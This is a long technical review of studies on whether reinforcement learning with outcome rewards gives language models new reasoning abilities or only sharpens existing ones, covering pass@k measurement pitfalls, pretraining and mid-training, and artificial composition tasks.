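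The hybrid hadn't got worse. A problem entered the group only if the hybrid solved it at least once in 16 tries, so its measured success rate on each problem was at least 6.25%. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 15% chance of qualifying, and when it does, its measured rate averages 6.7%.

The eight problems were selected because the other two models failed on them. A model with a true success rate of 3.6% has a 56% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so both models could have been as good as the hybrid on these problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't treat the eight problems as evidence that the hybrid goes beyond the trained model.

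Their comparison on all 120 AIME problems avoids this bias. With 256 tries, the hybrid solved 67.5%, about six points more than either the trained model or the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. A random mixture of complete answers from the two models, matched to the hybrid's pass@1, solved only 61.5%. So the trained model's token choices can help solve more problems than the model solves alone in 256 tries. Pass@k depends on both the model and how it is sampled, and a model whose answers have become less varied may still have useful knowledge.

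### What a sound test needs

The base and trained models should get the same number of tries and a token limit high enough that few answers from either are cut short. Researchers should also try simple changes to the base model's prompt, because a gain that one added word can produce isn't a new ability. When Zhang and colleagues made their base model begin each answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, its pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 13.2% and its pass@16 from 30% to 35%.

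Researchers can use one set of answers to find problems that seem newly solved and a separate set to measure how often each model solves them. Showing that a model rarely solves a problem takes many samples. After eight failures in a row, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 31%, while after 1,024 they can conclude that it is below 0.3%. For comparing averages over a whole benchmark, however, Yang finds that adding problems improves precision far more than drawing more answers to the same ones.

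When an answer is easy to guess, someone should check the reasoning without knowing which model wrote it. They should check solutions that an automatic judge accepted as well as those it rejected. Programming problems with thorough tests need such checks much less.

Problems that only the base model solved should go through the same resampling and reading as those that only the trained model solved. If 20 gains and 20 losses remain after these checks, the two models solve the same number of problems, but the 20 gains could still be real new abilities.

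## How good must the starting model be?

The comparisons so far mostly use released models, whose pretraining data outsiders can't fully inspect. When such a model solves a new problem after training, nobody can be sure whether it already had the necessary skill. Two studies instead pretrain their own models, so they can vary the starting model's skills while keeping the outcome-reward training the same.

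### Training from successive checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, saved checkpoints while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They applied GRPO directly to each checkpoint, sampling 32 answers per problem. In separate runs, they followed the usual order of fine-tuning the checkpoint on one worked solution per problem before applying GRPO. The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, a collection modelled on GSM8K and MATH.

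On the GSM8K-like problems, direct training could work from a checkpoint trained on 4 billion tokens, about a fifth of what a standard scaling rule recommends for a model of this size. Single-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 2% to 18%. From the 10-billion-token checkpoint on, direct training had higher single-try accuracy than fine-tuning alone and matched fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed. In one failed run, the reward on held-out problems reached only 0.1, the reward for correct formatting alone. The reported 18% comes from a successful run, so it shows what such a weak model can achieve but may not be typical. If every problem had a success rate of 2%, about 48% of groups of 32 would contain at least one correct answer. But Bansal and colleagues measured the 2% with eight worked examples in the prompt, and the rate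 at the start of training may have been lower.

Direct training also improved results on the harder MATH problems, but it scored lower than fine-tuning followed by GRPO at every checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the starting model. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same text scored higher before and after GRPO, but its gain from GRPO was no larger than the smaller model's. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from GRPO much larger. They conclude that relevant data matters more than model size. However, the extra text included over a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so some of the benefit may come from doing what amounts to fine-tuning during pretraining.

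Larger groups didn't make up for a low starting success rate. In a side experiment on problems that a 1-billion-parameter model solved at most 8 times in 64, training with groups of 5 and 64 reached similar final accuracy. The larger groups needed fewer problems but more computation to get there.

#### When pass@32 rises as well

Direct training raised pass@32 on GSM8K along with pass@1. When fine-tuning came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 considerably, and GRPO then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues infer that the sharpening reported elsewhere results from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

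Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because 32 tries are too few to tell sharpening from new ability in a weak model. If training raises a problem's success rate from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, even though the untrained model would almost certainly have solved the problem in 1,024 tries. The two routes also ended at about the same pass@32, so direct training gained more from GRPO because it started lower. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had only been pretrained, yet they overtook their trained versions at large k. Fine-tuning could explain that result only if similar solutions in the pretraining data had the same effect as fine-tuning.

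When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on all available solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning alone gave a higher pass@32 than either direct training or GRPO after fine-tuning. Training on many different correct solutions seems to widen coverage more than training on the model's own answers.

### Which base-model scores predict the result?

Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before GRPO also tended to have a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the base model's pass@k as a quick check of whether training will work. But if training raised every checkpoint's pass@k by the same amount, those that started higher would still finish higher, so this pattern alone doesn't show that better checkpoints learn more.

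*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) ran a harder test by comparing robot-control models with similar single-try scores, and found that pass@k at large k better predicted performance after reinforcement learning. Large-k pass@k did not rank checkpoints reliably when their single-try scores differed a lot. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also recommends using large-k pass@k, along with the loss on held-out examples, to choose among fine-tuned language models. Repeating the same fine-tuning data can keep raising a model's score while the model overfits, and this overfitting leaves less to gain from reinforcement learning.

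More fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can even make training fail. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes of fine-tuning, and the runs that started after 1 and 16 passes eventually collapsed.

Base-model scores predict gains on individual problems much less accurately. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), the best signal from the base model had a correlation with these gains of only 0.36 for one base model and 0.17 for another. Gains from an earlier training run of the same base model were a better predictor.

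### Problems just beyond the familiar range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the content of pretraining more tightly. They generated arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations, or arithmetic steps, each required. For example, a problem might describe how the numbers of different schools in several towns are related, and the model has to find one of those numbers. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every required step and the final result were right, so lucky guesses could not raise pass@k.

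The pretrained model solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations within 128 tries, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges:

| Operations in the training problems | Relation to pretraining | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Familiar | Levels off |
| 9–12 | Partly familiar | Rises clearly |
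| 11–14 | Just beyond | Rises clearly |
| 17–20 | Far beyond | Levels off |

On familiar problems, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. The base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 tries, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on the harder problems by up to 42 points. The base model rarely solved these training problems, but it did so often enough that some groups contained a correct answer. On problems with 17 to 20 operations, almost every group would have contained only wrong answers.

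Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped the model solve problems with 15 to 20, which it had never practised. This may be because long problems use the same steps as shorter ones, so making each step more reliable greatly improves success on them, as it does on long agent tasks.

This is stronger evidence of wider coverage than most results from released models, because the researchers knew what the model had seen and checked its reasoning. It still doesn't show that the base model's success rate was zero, so some of the gain could come from amplifying solutions too rare to appear in 128 tries.

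Zhang and colleagues use these results to reconcile the two sides of the sharpening debate. In their view, studies that found only sharpening tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while studies that found new abilities used unfamiliar tasks. That explains only part of the disagreement, because training lowered pass@256 on the competition problems that Yue and colleagues held out, even though those problems also left room for improvement.

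In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining problems in the hardest familiar range and always ran GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Models that had seen more hard problems did better both before and after GRPO. The gain from GRPO was largest when hard problems made up about 20% of pretraining, with pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rising by more than 22 points. When they made up half, GRPO added less, but the final model was better.

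### How little exposure is enough?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether GRPO could transfer a skill to an unfamiliar setting. The pretraining data included problems about animals in zoos, which required 2 to 20 operations. Its problems about schools were all of the simplest kind, with 2 operations, and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. GRPO then used an equal mix of zoo and school problems of every length.

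With 0% or 0.1%, the model did not learn to solve the longer school problems. With 1%, it learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model could apparently combine the basic school vocabulary with the long chains of reasoning it had learned from zoo problems. Training reward rose only when the model had seen enough of the school setting, as one would expect if models that had seen less of it produced too few correct answers to reinforce.

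The 1% threshold doesn't always apply. When school problems of every length made up 0.1% of pretraining data, the model improved on them after GRPO even if GRPO used only zoo problems. A few examples covering every length may therefore help more than many simple ones. The mix of problems in GRPO also matters. When simple school problems made up 1% of pretraining data, GRPO brought little improvement on longer ones if they made up 0% or 1% of its training problems. At 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points.

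### Raising the starting success rate with mid-training

If a base model solves too few of the target problems, developers can add mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that continues ordinary text prediction on data closer to the target tasks. This can raise the model's success rate on those tasks before outcome-reward training begins, so that more groups of sampled answers contain a correct one.

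Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training with GRPO by training both stages mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations and dividing a fixed amount of computation between them. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on GRPO gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. The opposite split gave the best pass@1 on harder problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the combination beat GRPO alone by 10.8%. With larger budgets, GRPO alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training thus saves computation, but in this setting GRPO could do without it with a large enough budget. Mid-training also had the advantage of data with complete worked solutions, while GRPO learned only whether an answer passed.

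#### Mid-training in larger models

Mid-training may help explain why some model families respond to reinforcement learning much better than others. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave two pretrained models with 3 billion parameters the same GRPO training. Qwen2.5 improved substantially, while Llama-3.2 barely improved and began writing a boxed answer first, then repeating itself up to the length limit. After mid-training on high-quality mathematical text and worked reasoning, Llama models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of equal size. Wang and colleagues note that the benefit of more mid-training often didn't show in the model's scores until after GRPO, which further limits how well base-model tests can predict results.

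*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-training on models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using about 27 billion tokens of general text, mathematics, code and science. The table gives the average scores of three of these models across mathematics, code and science.

| Model | Before | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 21.1% | 29.7% |
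| Granite-3.3-8B | 11.2% | 29.5% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2% | 25.1% | 35.1% |

When Runwal and colleagues skipped mid-training, these three models stayed near zero on AIME throughout reinforcement learning. A fourth model, Nemotron-H, made moderate progress, possibly because its pretraining data contained more mathematics.

The comparison may overstate how essential mid-training is. For the mathematics part of the training set, Runwal and colleagues chose problems that the mid-trained Granite model solved exactly once in 16 tries. They trained the much weaker models without mid-training on the same problems. Easier problems might have given those models far more correct answers to learn from.

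Runwal and colleagues also tracked programming problems that the mid-trained Granite model had failed in all 16 tries. The model's success rate on them rose steadily during reinforcement learning, which they interpret as an expansion of what it can solve. But a model can fail 16 times on a problem it occasionally solves, so it may already have been able to solve many of these problems before reinforcement learning.

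A better starting model doesn't necessarily gain more from reinforcement learning. In *MidTool* (2026), models mid-trained to use software tools began reinforcement learning with higher rewards and improved faster, but models without mid-training later almost caught up on the training tasks. The mid-trained models kept a clear advantage on other tests of tool use. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that a mid-trained model kept a lead of about two points in software repair during 20 steps of GRPO, but cautions that such a short run can't show whether mid-training increases the gain from GRPO.

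Extra training can also damage an already strong model. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), mid-training by imitation lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base.

### Component skills or complete solutions?

A model could be good enough because it sometimes solves whole problems, or because it has mastered each skill they require. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates these two possibilities with a task that uses only two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from nine to zero. Each test problem combines two to four operations, with at least one of each kind.

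Qu fine-tuned three small models on either the first operation alone or both operations separately. Some then received 100 or 300 examples of combined problems. All got the same GRPO training, which rewarded only a fully correct sequence. The table gives pass@1 for two of the three models. Results after GRPO are averaged over three seeds.

| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B before | Qwen3-1.7B after | Gemma-3-1B before | Gemma-3-1B after |
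|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First operation, 100 combined examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First operation, 300 combined examples | 0.3% | 17.2% | 0.1% | 23.4% |
| Both operations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 98.9% |

Qwen3 performed each operation perfectly on its own, but it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 tries each and learned nothing from GRPO. The third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, failed in the same way.

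Gemma also started at zero on the test problems, yet it improved a great deal. Qu found in the training logs that, before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes were apparently enough for learning to begin. A model that scores zero on a test set can therefore still learn, because learning depends on whether it solves any of the problems it trains on.

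Component skills still help, because they make complete solutions easier to reach. After the same 100 combined examples, the Qwen3 model that had learned both operations solved 6.4% of problems, while the one that had learned only the first solved none. But testing a skill on its own can fail to detect it. After 300 combined examples, the models that had never been trained on the second operation alone still failed almost every isolated test of it, though they used it correctly in some complete solutions.

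Training directly requires the base model to solve some training problems, often enough for successes to appear in the limited number of samples that training can draw. Component skills are an indirect requirement, and Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that measuring them improves predictions based on the success rate alone. A nonzero success rate also doesn't guarantee that training will work, as the failed seeds in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues show.

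### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a continuous relationship between the starting model's quality and its performance after training, rather than a threshold. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on lists of possible continuations and trained some of them with GRPO on chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the higher its single-try score after GRPO, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of GRPO. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster.

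When total computation was small, longer pretraining helped more than starting GRPO earlier. As total computation grew, the best share of it to use for GRPO rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. This is consistent with the early success that Bansal and colleagues found, because training can work from a weak checkpoint and still be a poor use of computation.

Shen and colleagues found the same relationship in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. The relationship is therefore not limited to chess, although a model of that size is still small. In chess, GRPO hardly changed pass@16 for all but the smallest model, so training doesn't always widen coverage as Zhang and colleagues observed, even in a controlled setting.

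GRPO needs some correct answers whatever the size of the model. In the experiments with larger models, too, the content of earlier training strongly affected what reinforcement learning achieved. The specific thresholds are much less likely to hold in other settings. Reinforcement learning worked after the model had trained on 4 billion tokens, but the problems were easy and the corpus contained far more mathematics than ordinary web text.

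The 1% result comes from a single corpus size, where 1% is 100 million tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 100 million would be only 0.001%. The experiment can't show whether a larger model would need the same share or the same number of tokens, and in a corpus of that size the two requirements differ by a factor of a thousand.

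## Can training build strategies that the base model almost never produces?

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed a thousand times, it may have found a new method, or it may only be making fewer mistakes with an old one. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so several research groups have built artificial tasks in which they know what skills the model has learned. In some of these tasks, a program can check every step of an answer.

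### A language with known rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a language of 20 symbols. Each symbol can expand into one of up to three fixed strings, and each string can contract back into only one symbol. They pretrained a small model from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions. Every line applied only one rule.

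They then used GRPO to train the model to contract a word back into the single symbol it came from. An answer earned the reward if it fit within 256 tokens, its lines had the right format, and the last line ended in the right symbol. A solution with one rule per line fits at level 1, but it is one step too long at level 2 and two steps too long at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are harder still. Training used only levels 1 to 3. The table shows how the pretrained model did on 16 held-out problems per level.

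| Level | pass@64 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

After training, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 tries. The base model had failed all 16,384 tries at each level, so its average success rate is very probably below 0.02%. At that rate, 16 tries would solve about 0.3% of the problems. More sampling might produce an occasional success, but the base model clearly couldn't solve these problems in a practical number of tries.

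### Merging steps into shortcuts

The trained model got under the token limit by writing fewer lines. Suppose that dff contracts to b, ae to c, and bc to a. The model can then reduce the word dffae to a in several ways:

| Method | Lines |
|---|---|
| One rule per line | dffae → bae, bae → bc, bc → a |
| Parallel contraction, which applies two separate rules at once | dffae → bc, bc → a |
| Macro contraction, which merges two successive rules | dffae → bae, bae → a |

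In the macro contraction, ae becomes c and then the resulting bc becomes a, but the model writes only the final result. Each line contains the word before and after the change, so skipping a line saves many tokens.

The reward didn't depend on whether the steps were legal, so the model could also have jumped straight from a word to a symbol. With 20 symbols, a model that picked the symbol at random would get the right one at least once in 16 tries 56% of the time. A pass@16 score alone is therefore poor evidence of a new strategy. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every rewrite against the grammar and found that illegal ones stayed rare under GRPO.

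The shortcuts also appeared late. Early in training, the model mostly became more reliable at applying single rules. Macro contractions began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. By the end, most macro contractions reused a pattern the model had found earlier.

Whether the model developed shortcuts depended on its pretraining data. When Abdulsalam and colleagues made contractions less likely to follow one another in that data, the model hardly developed shortcuts, even if the total number of contractions stayed the same. So the base model needed pretraining on reducing words over several steps, as well as knowledge of each rule.

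### Why imitation copies useless steps

Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. The rejection-tuned model still produced plenty of new rewrites, but far more of them were illegal.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with the arithmetic of a group. Take any feature of an answer, such as a particular rewrite. If n of the G answers are correct, and k₊ correct answers and k₋ incorrect ones contain the feature, GRPO's push on it is proportional to

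k₊/n − k₋/(G − n),

which is the feature's share among the successes minus its share among the failures. Suppose two of four answers are correct. Both contain a valid shortcut that neither failure contains, and one also contains an illegal rewrite that appears in both failures. The shortcut gets 1 − 0 = 1, and the illegal rewrite gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and imitates both correct answers in full, including the illegal rewrite.

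Imitation and GRPO differ less than this example suggests. Imitation also makes a rewrite rarer if it appears in a smaller share of correct answers than of all the model's answers, as it does here (50% versus 75%). With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would move the model in the same direction on any one problem. They differ when groups of samples are small. If only one answer in four is correct, imitation reinforces everything in that answer, while GRPO's penalties on the three failures cancel the reinforcement of anything all four answers share.

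Easy problems, which made up 60% of the training set, may also have held rejection fine-tuning back. It keeps training on correct answers to problems the model has mastered, whereas GRPO stops training on a problem when all four answers are correct. Testing GRPO without the penalties on failures would show how much each explanation contributes.

### The same effect in a pretrained language model

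Each shortcut in the artificial language is a fixed string, so the small model might have memorised the ones that were rewarded. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens, changed the variable names in every problem and fine-tuned the model to simplify one gate per line. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

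The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries each. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut, and none contained an illegal step. The table shows how often the trained model correctly applied particular shortcuts where they were possible.

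| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model applied the shortcuts to new variables and extended them to a related case that training had never required. It didn't find the last shortcut, which works differently from the other three.

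This experiment is weaker evidence of a new ability than the one with the artificial language. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data almost certainly included these identities under the usual gate names. The fine-tuning also taught the model to write out every gate, so part of GRPO's effect may have been to undo that habit and connect the new tokens to knowledge the model already had.

### Combining functions that the model already knows

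In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately through rejection fine-tuning, and after that showed it only the names.

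Next, they trained copies of this model on problems built from some of the functions and tested the copies on combinations of the remaining functions. They compared DAPO, with 16 answers per problem, to several rounds of rejection fine-tuning. The figures are approximate.

| Training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
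| Reinforcement learning, two functions | 64% | 27–30% | 15% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% | not above its three-function level |

Training on pairs of functions carried over to longer chains, but training on single functions did not. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024. The sharpening claim rests on the opposite pattern, in which the starting model overtakes the trained one as the number of tries increases.

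Yuan and colleagues also had another model sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers dealt with only part of the chain, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After training on pairs, no answers ignored the chain, and most of the remaining errors were slips in applying a single function.

However, these errors suggest that reinforcement learning may partly have restored a skill that the earlier fine-tuning had hidden. Llama had surely seen nested functions in pretraining, but the fine-tuning used only single-function problems, so it may have taught the model to stop after one function. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a similar objection, which is why they pretrained their own model.

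### When a model knows only one strategy

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with arbitrarily labelled numbers from 0 to 10, which wrap round so that 10 + 1 = 0. The model has to find the result of applying several operations to a starting number in evaluation problems, and the starting number that led to a given result in inversion problems.

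The researchers taught the model two strategies for solving problems such as x + 3 + 1 = 3 in arithmetic modulo 11. Backward reasoning, which suits inversion problems, undoes the operations one by one: 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 − 3 = 10. Forward reasoning, which suits evaluation problems, applies the operations in order to build the equation x + 4 = 3, then solves it. After fine-tuning the model on problems with two to five operations, the researchers ran GRPO on problems with six to nine.

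| Strategies taught | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after | All problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% | 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% | 95.7% |

The model that started with both strategies learned within about 40 steps which to use for each problem, and then became more accurate with both. The models that started with only one never learned the other.

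This failure occurred even though, at a success rate of 11%, about 60% of groups of eight contain at least one correct answer. With only 11 possible answers, a random guess is right 9% of the time, so most of the correct answers were probably lucky. GRPO could compare right and wrong answers, but the comparison gave it almost no information about how to solve the problem. For training to work, the base model therefore needs some successes that come from a usable method, and p alone doesn't show whether it has them.

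Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition, using problems in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. GRPO on problems with three to five parts helped a good deal if the fine-tuning data had included two-part examples. Without such examples it did not help, even though the model could solve the individual parts. They note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

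### Why do the results differ?

Seed examples are one possible explanation, and other experiments support it. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four string functions. Training first on composed examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied what each training stage contained, using the string task of Yuan and colleagues. Models generalised best when fine-tuning covered every function within composed examples and reinforcement learning then focused on new combinations.

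But composed examples aren't always necessary. Yuan and colleagues used none in fine-tuning, and Gemma succeeded without them in Qu's experiments, apparently because it could already solve a few of the combined training problems. Seed examples may matter mainly because they help a model solve some of these problems.

The design of the tasks supports the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible chains, which their starting model could often solve given many tries. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning on problems with at least three parts, so a model without seed examples had no easy combinations to practise on. Adding two-part problems to reinforcement learning but not to fine-tuning would test this directly.

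Some strategies are also easier for a model to find by chance than others. Merging two neighbouring steps is a small change to a solution that already works, and it is rewarded immediately if the solution then fits the token limit. Switching from forward to backward reasoning changes the whole solution, and a partial switch gets no reward. This may be why shortcuts emerged in one study and a second strategy never emerged in the other.

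Training length explains less of the difference between these results. Yuan and colleagues saw composition emerge within about 600 steps, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, direct reinforcement learning still failed with twice as many training tokens as the method that used composed examples. Longer training did matter in the artificial language, where a run that ended at iteration 5,000 would have missed most of the shortcuts. But that model had successes to learn from throughout training.

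### What carries over to other problems

Practising skills together seems to work better than practising them apart. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on data structures such as lists and search trees. In a single-skill problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed problem, it has to make further insertions and deletions and then give the final list.

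Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on single operations often improved those operations but did little for composed problems. Training it with GRPO on composed problems improved both. The difference between the two approaches was largest on tasks where the model had to work along separate branches and then merge the results. On these tasks, models trained on single operations performed each operation almost perfectly, but their accuracy soon fell to near zero as the problems grew.

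Transfer from single-step to composed problems is harder partly because small error rates add up over many operations, as they do on long agent tasks. Composed problems also produce situations that rarely occur in single-step practice, such as a deletion straight after an insertion, and the model's error rate in those situations may be much higher. Transfer from composed to single-step problems is easier because the first step of a composed problem is itself a single-step problem.

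*OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning on separate skills often scored above 69% on each one but improved little on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead joined pairs of mathematics problems for training. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model then scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. Because 40.3% is already high, the gain is evidence of better composition but not of a new ability to compose.

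The ability to compose skills can transfer between tasks. In the Countdown puzzle, the model has to combine given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on both simple Countdown puzzles and single string functions, and it solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs of functions raised this to 35%. A model that had the same string training but had never practised Countdown failed completely.

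In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown to test new combinations separately from longer problems. They removed from the training set every puzzle with the pattern A/B + C or its four-number extensions. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still learned to use these patterns. Before training, it could write such expressions but rarely did for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many samples as training used. It therefore learned when to use patterns it could already write.

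The shape of a solution also affected how well the model learned it. In four-number puzzles where division came last, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61% of the time for patterns such as A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues suggest that the model has to commit to "A divided by" before it has worked out the rest. Two problems with the same number of steps can therefore differ a lot in how soon the model learns to solve them.

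### How easy problems open the way to hard ones

A model can almost always fail a problem that needs several rare steps, even if it takes each step now and then. Suppose it takes a useful shortcut 1% of the time when it has the chance. It solves a problem that needs one shortcut 1% of the time, but a problem that needs three only once in a million tries. Even 1,024 samples of the harder problem would include a solution just 0.1% of the time, so practically every training group would have zero advantage.

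The easier problem does produce some mixed groups. If training on it raises the shortcut's frequency to 50%, the success rate on the harder problem rises to 12.5%, and the model has an 88% chance of solving it within 16 tries, even though it may never have trained on such a problem. This calculation assumes that the shortcuts are independent and work equally well in both problems, but it shows how making a single step more common can cause a large jump in pass@k.

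The training mix in the artificial language fits this account. Level 1 problems supplied the early successes, levels 2 and 3 rewarded saving one or two lines, and the model became able to solve levels 4 and 5 without training on them. But Abdulsalam and colleagues didn't try training without the easy problems, so they haven't shown that the mix was necessary.

Training on easy problems alone isn't enough either. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran GRPO on problems no harder than those used in fine-tuning, the model with both strategies reached only 60.0% on longer problems, compared with 95.7% after training on harder problems. From the easy problems, the model learned which strategy to choose but not how to carry it out reliably over more steps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found that training helps most on problems just beyond the familiar range.

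### Is a new combination a new ability?

Yuan and colleagues count a combination as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat better composition as improving an existing strategy, and report no new strategies in their experiments. This dispute is partly about what "new" means. Every answer is a combination of tokens that the base model could already produce, so if no combination counted as new, no training method could teach a model anything new.

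The disagreement has more substance if both sides specify whether they are counting individual steps or complete solutions. In the example with three shortcuts, training only sharpened the individual step, yet it raised the probability of the complete solution from one in a million to one in eight. The results at levels 4 and 5 contradict the strict sharpening claim but are compatible with a weaker one, that training builds on steps the base model already takes occasionally.

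None of these experiments shows outcome rewards supplying a missing component. The string-trained model without Countdown practice failed at Countdown, and the models with one arithmetic strategy never found the other. Similarly, He and colleagues saw only modest gains on tasks that required skills the training problems didn't involve, such as working with points in several dimensions.

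## What does theory say about problems the base model almost never solves?

If the base model solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p tries on average to produce a first correct answer. A problem with a tiny success rate therefore takes many samples to solve, but sampling is certain to fail only if the rate is exactly zero. The softmax function, which turns a model's logits into token probabilities, never outputs exactly zero.

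The number of attempts needed to get a correct solution can grow very fast as problems get harder. If a solution needs 20 correct choices in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, its success rate p is about one in a million. With 40 choices, p is about one in a trillion.

### When a steep cost looks like a wall

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. They pretrained small models on games they had generated, so they could control how often the models saw a player switch to the hammer in time.

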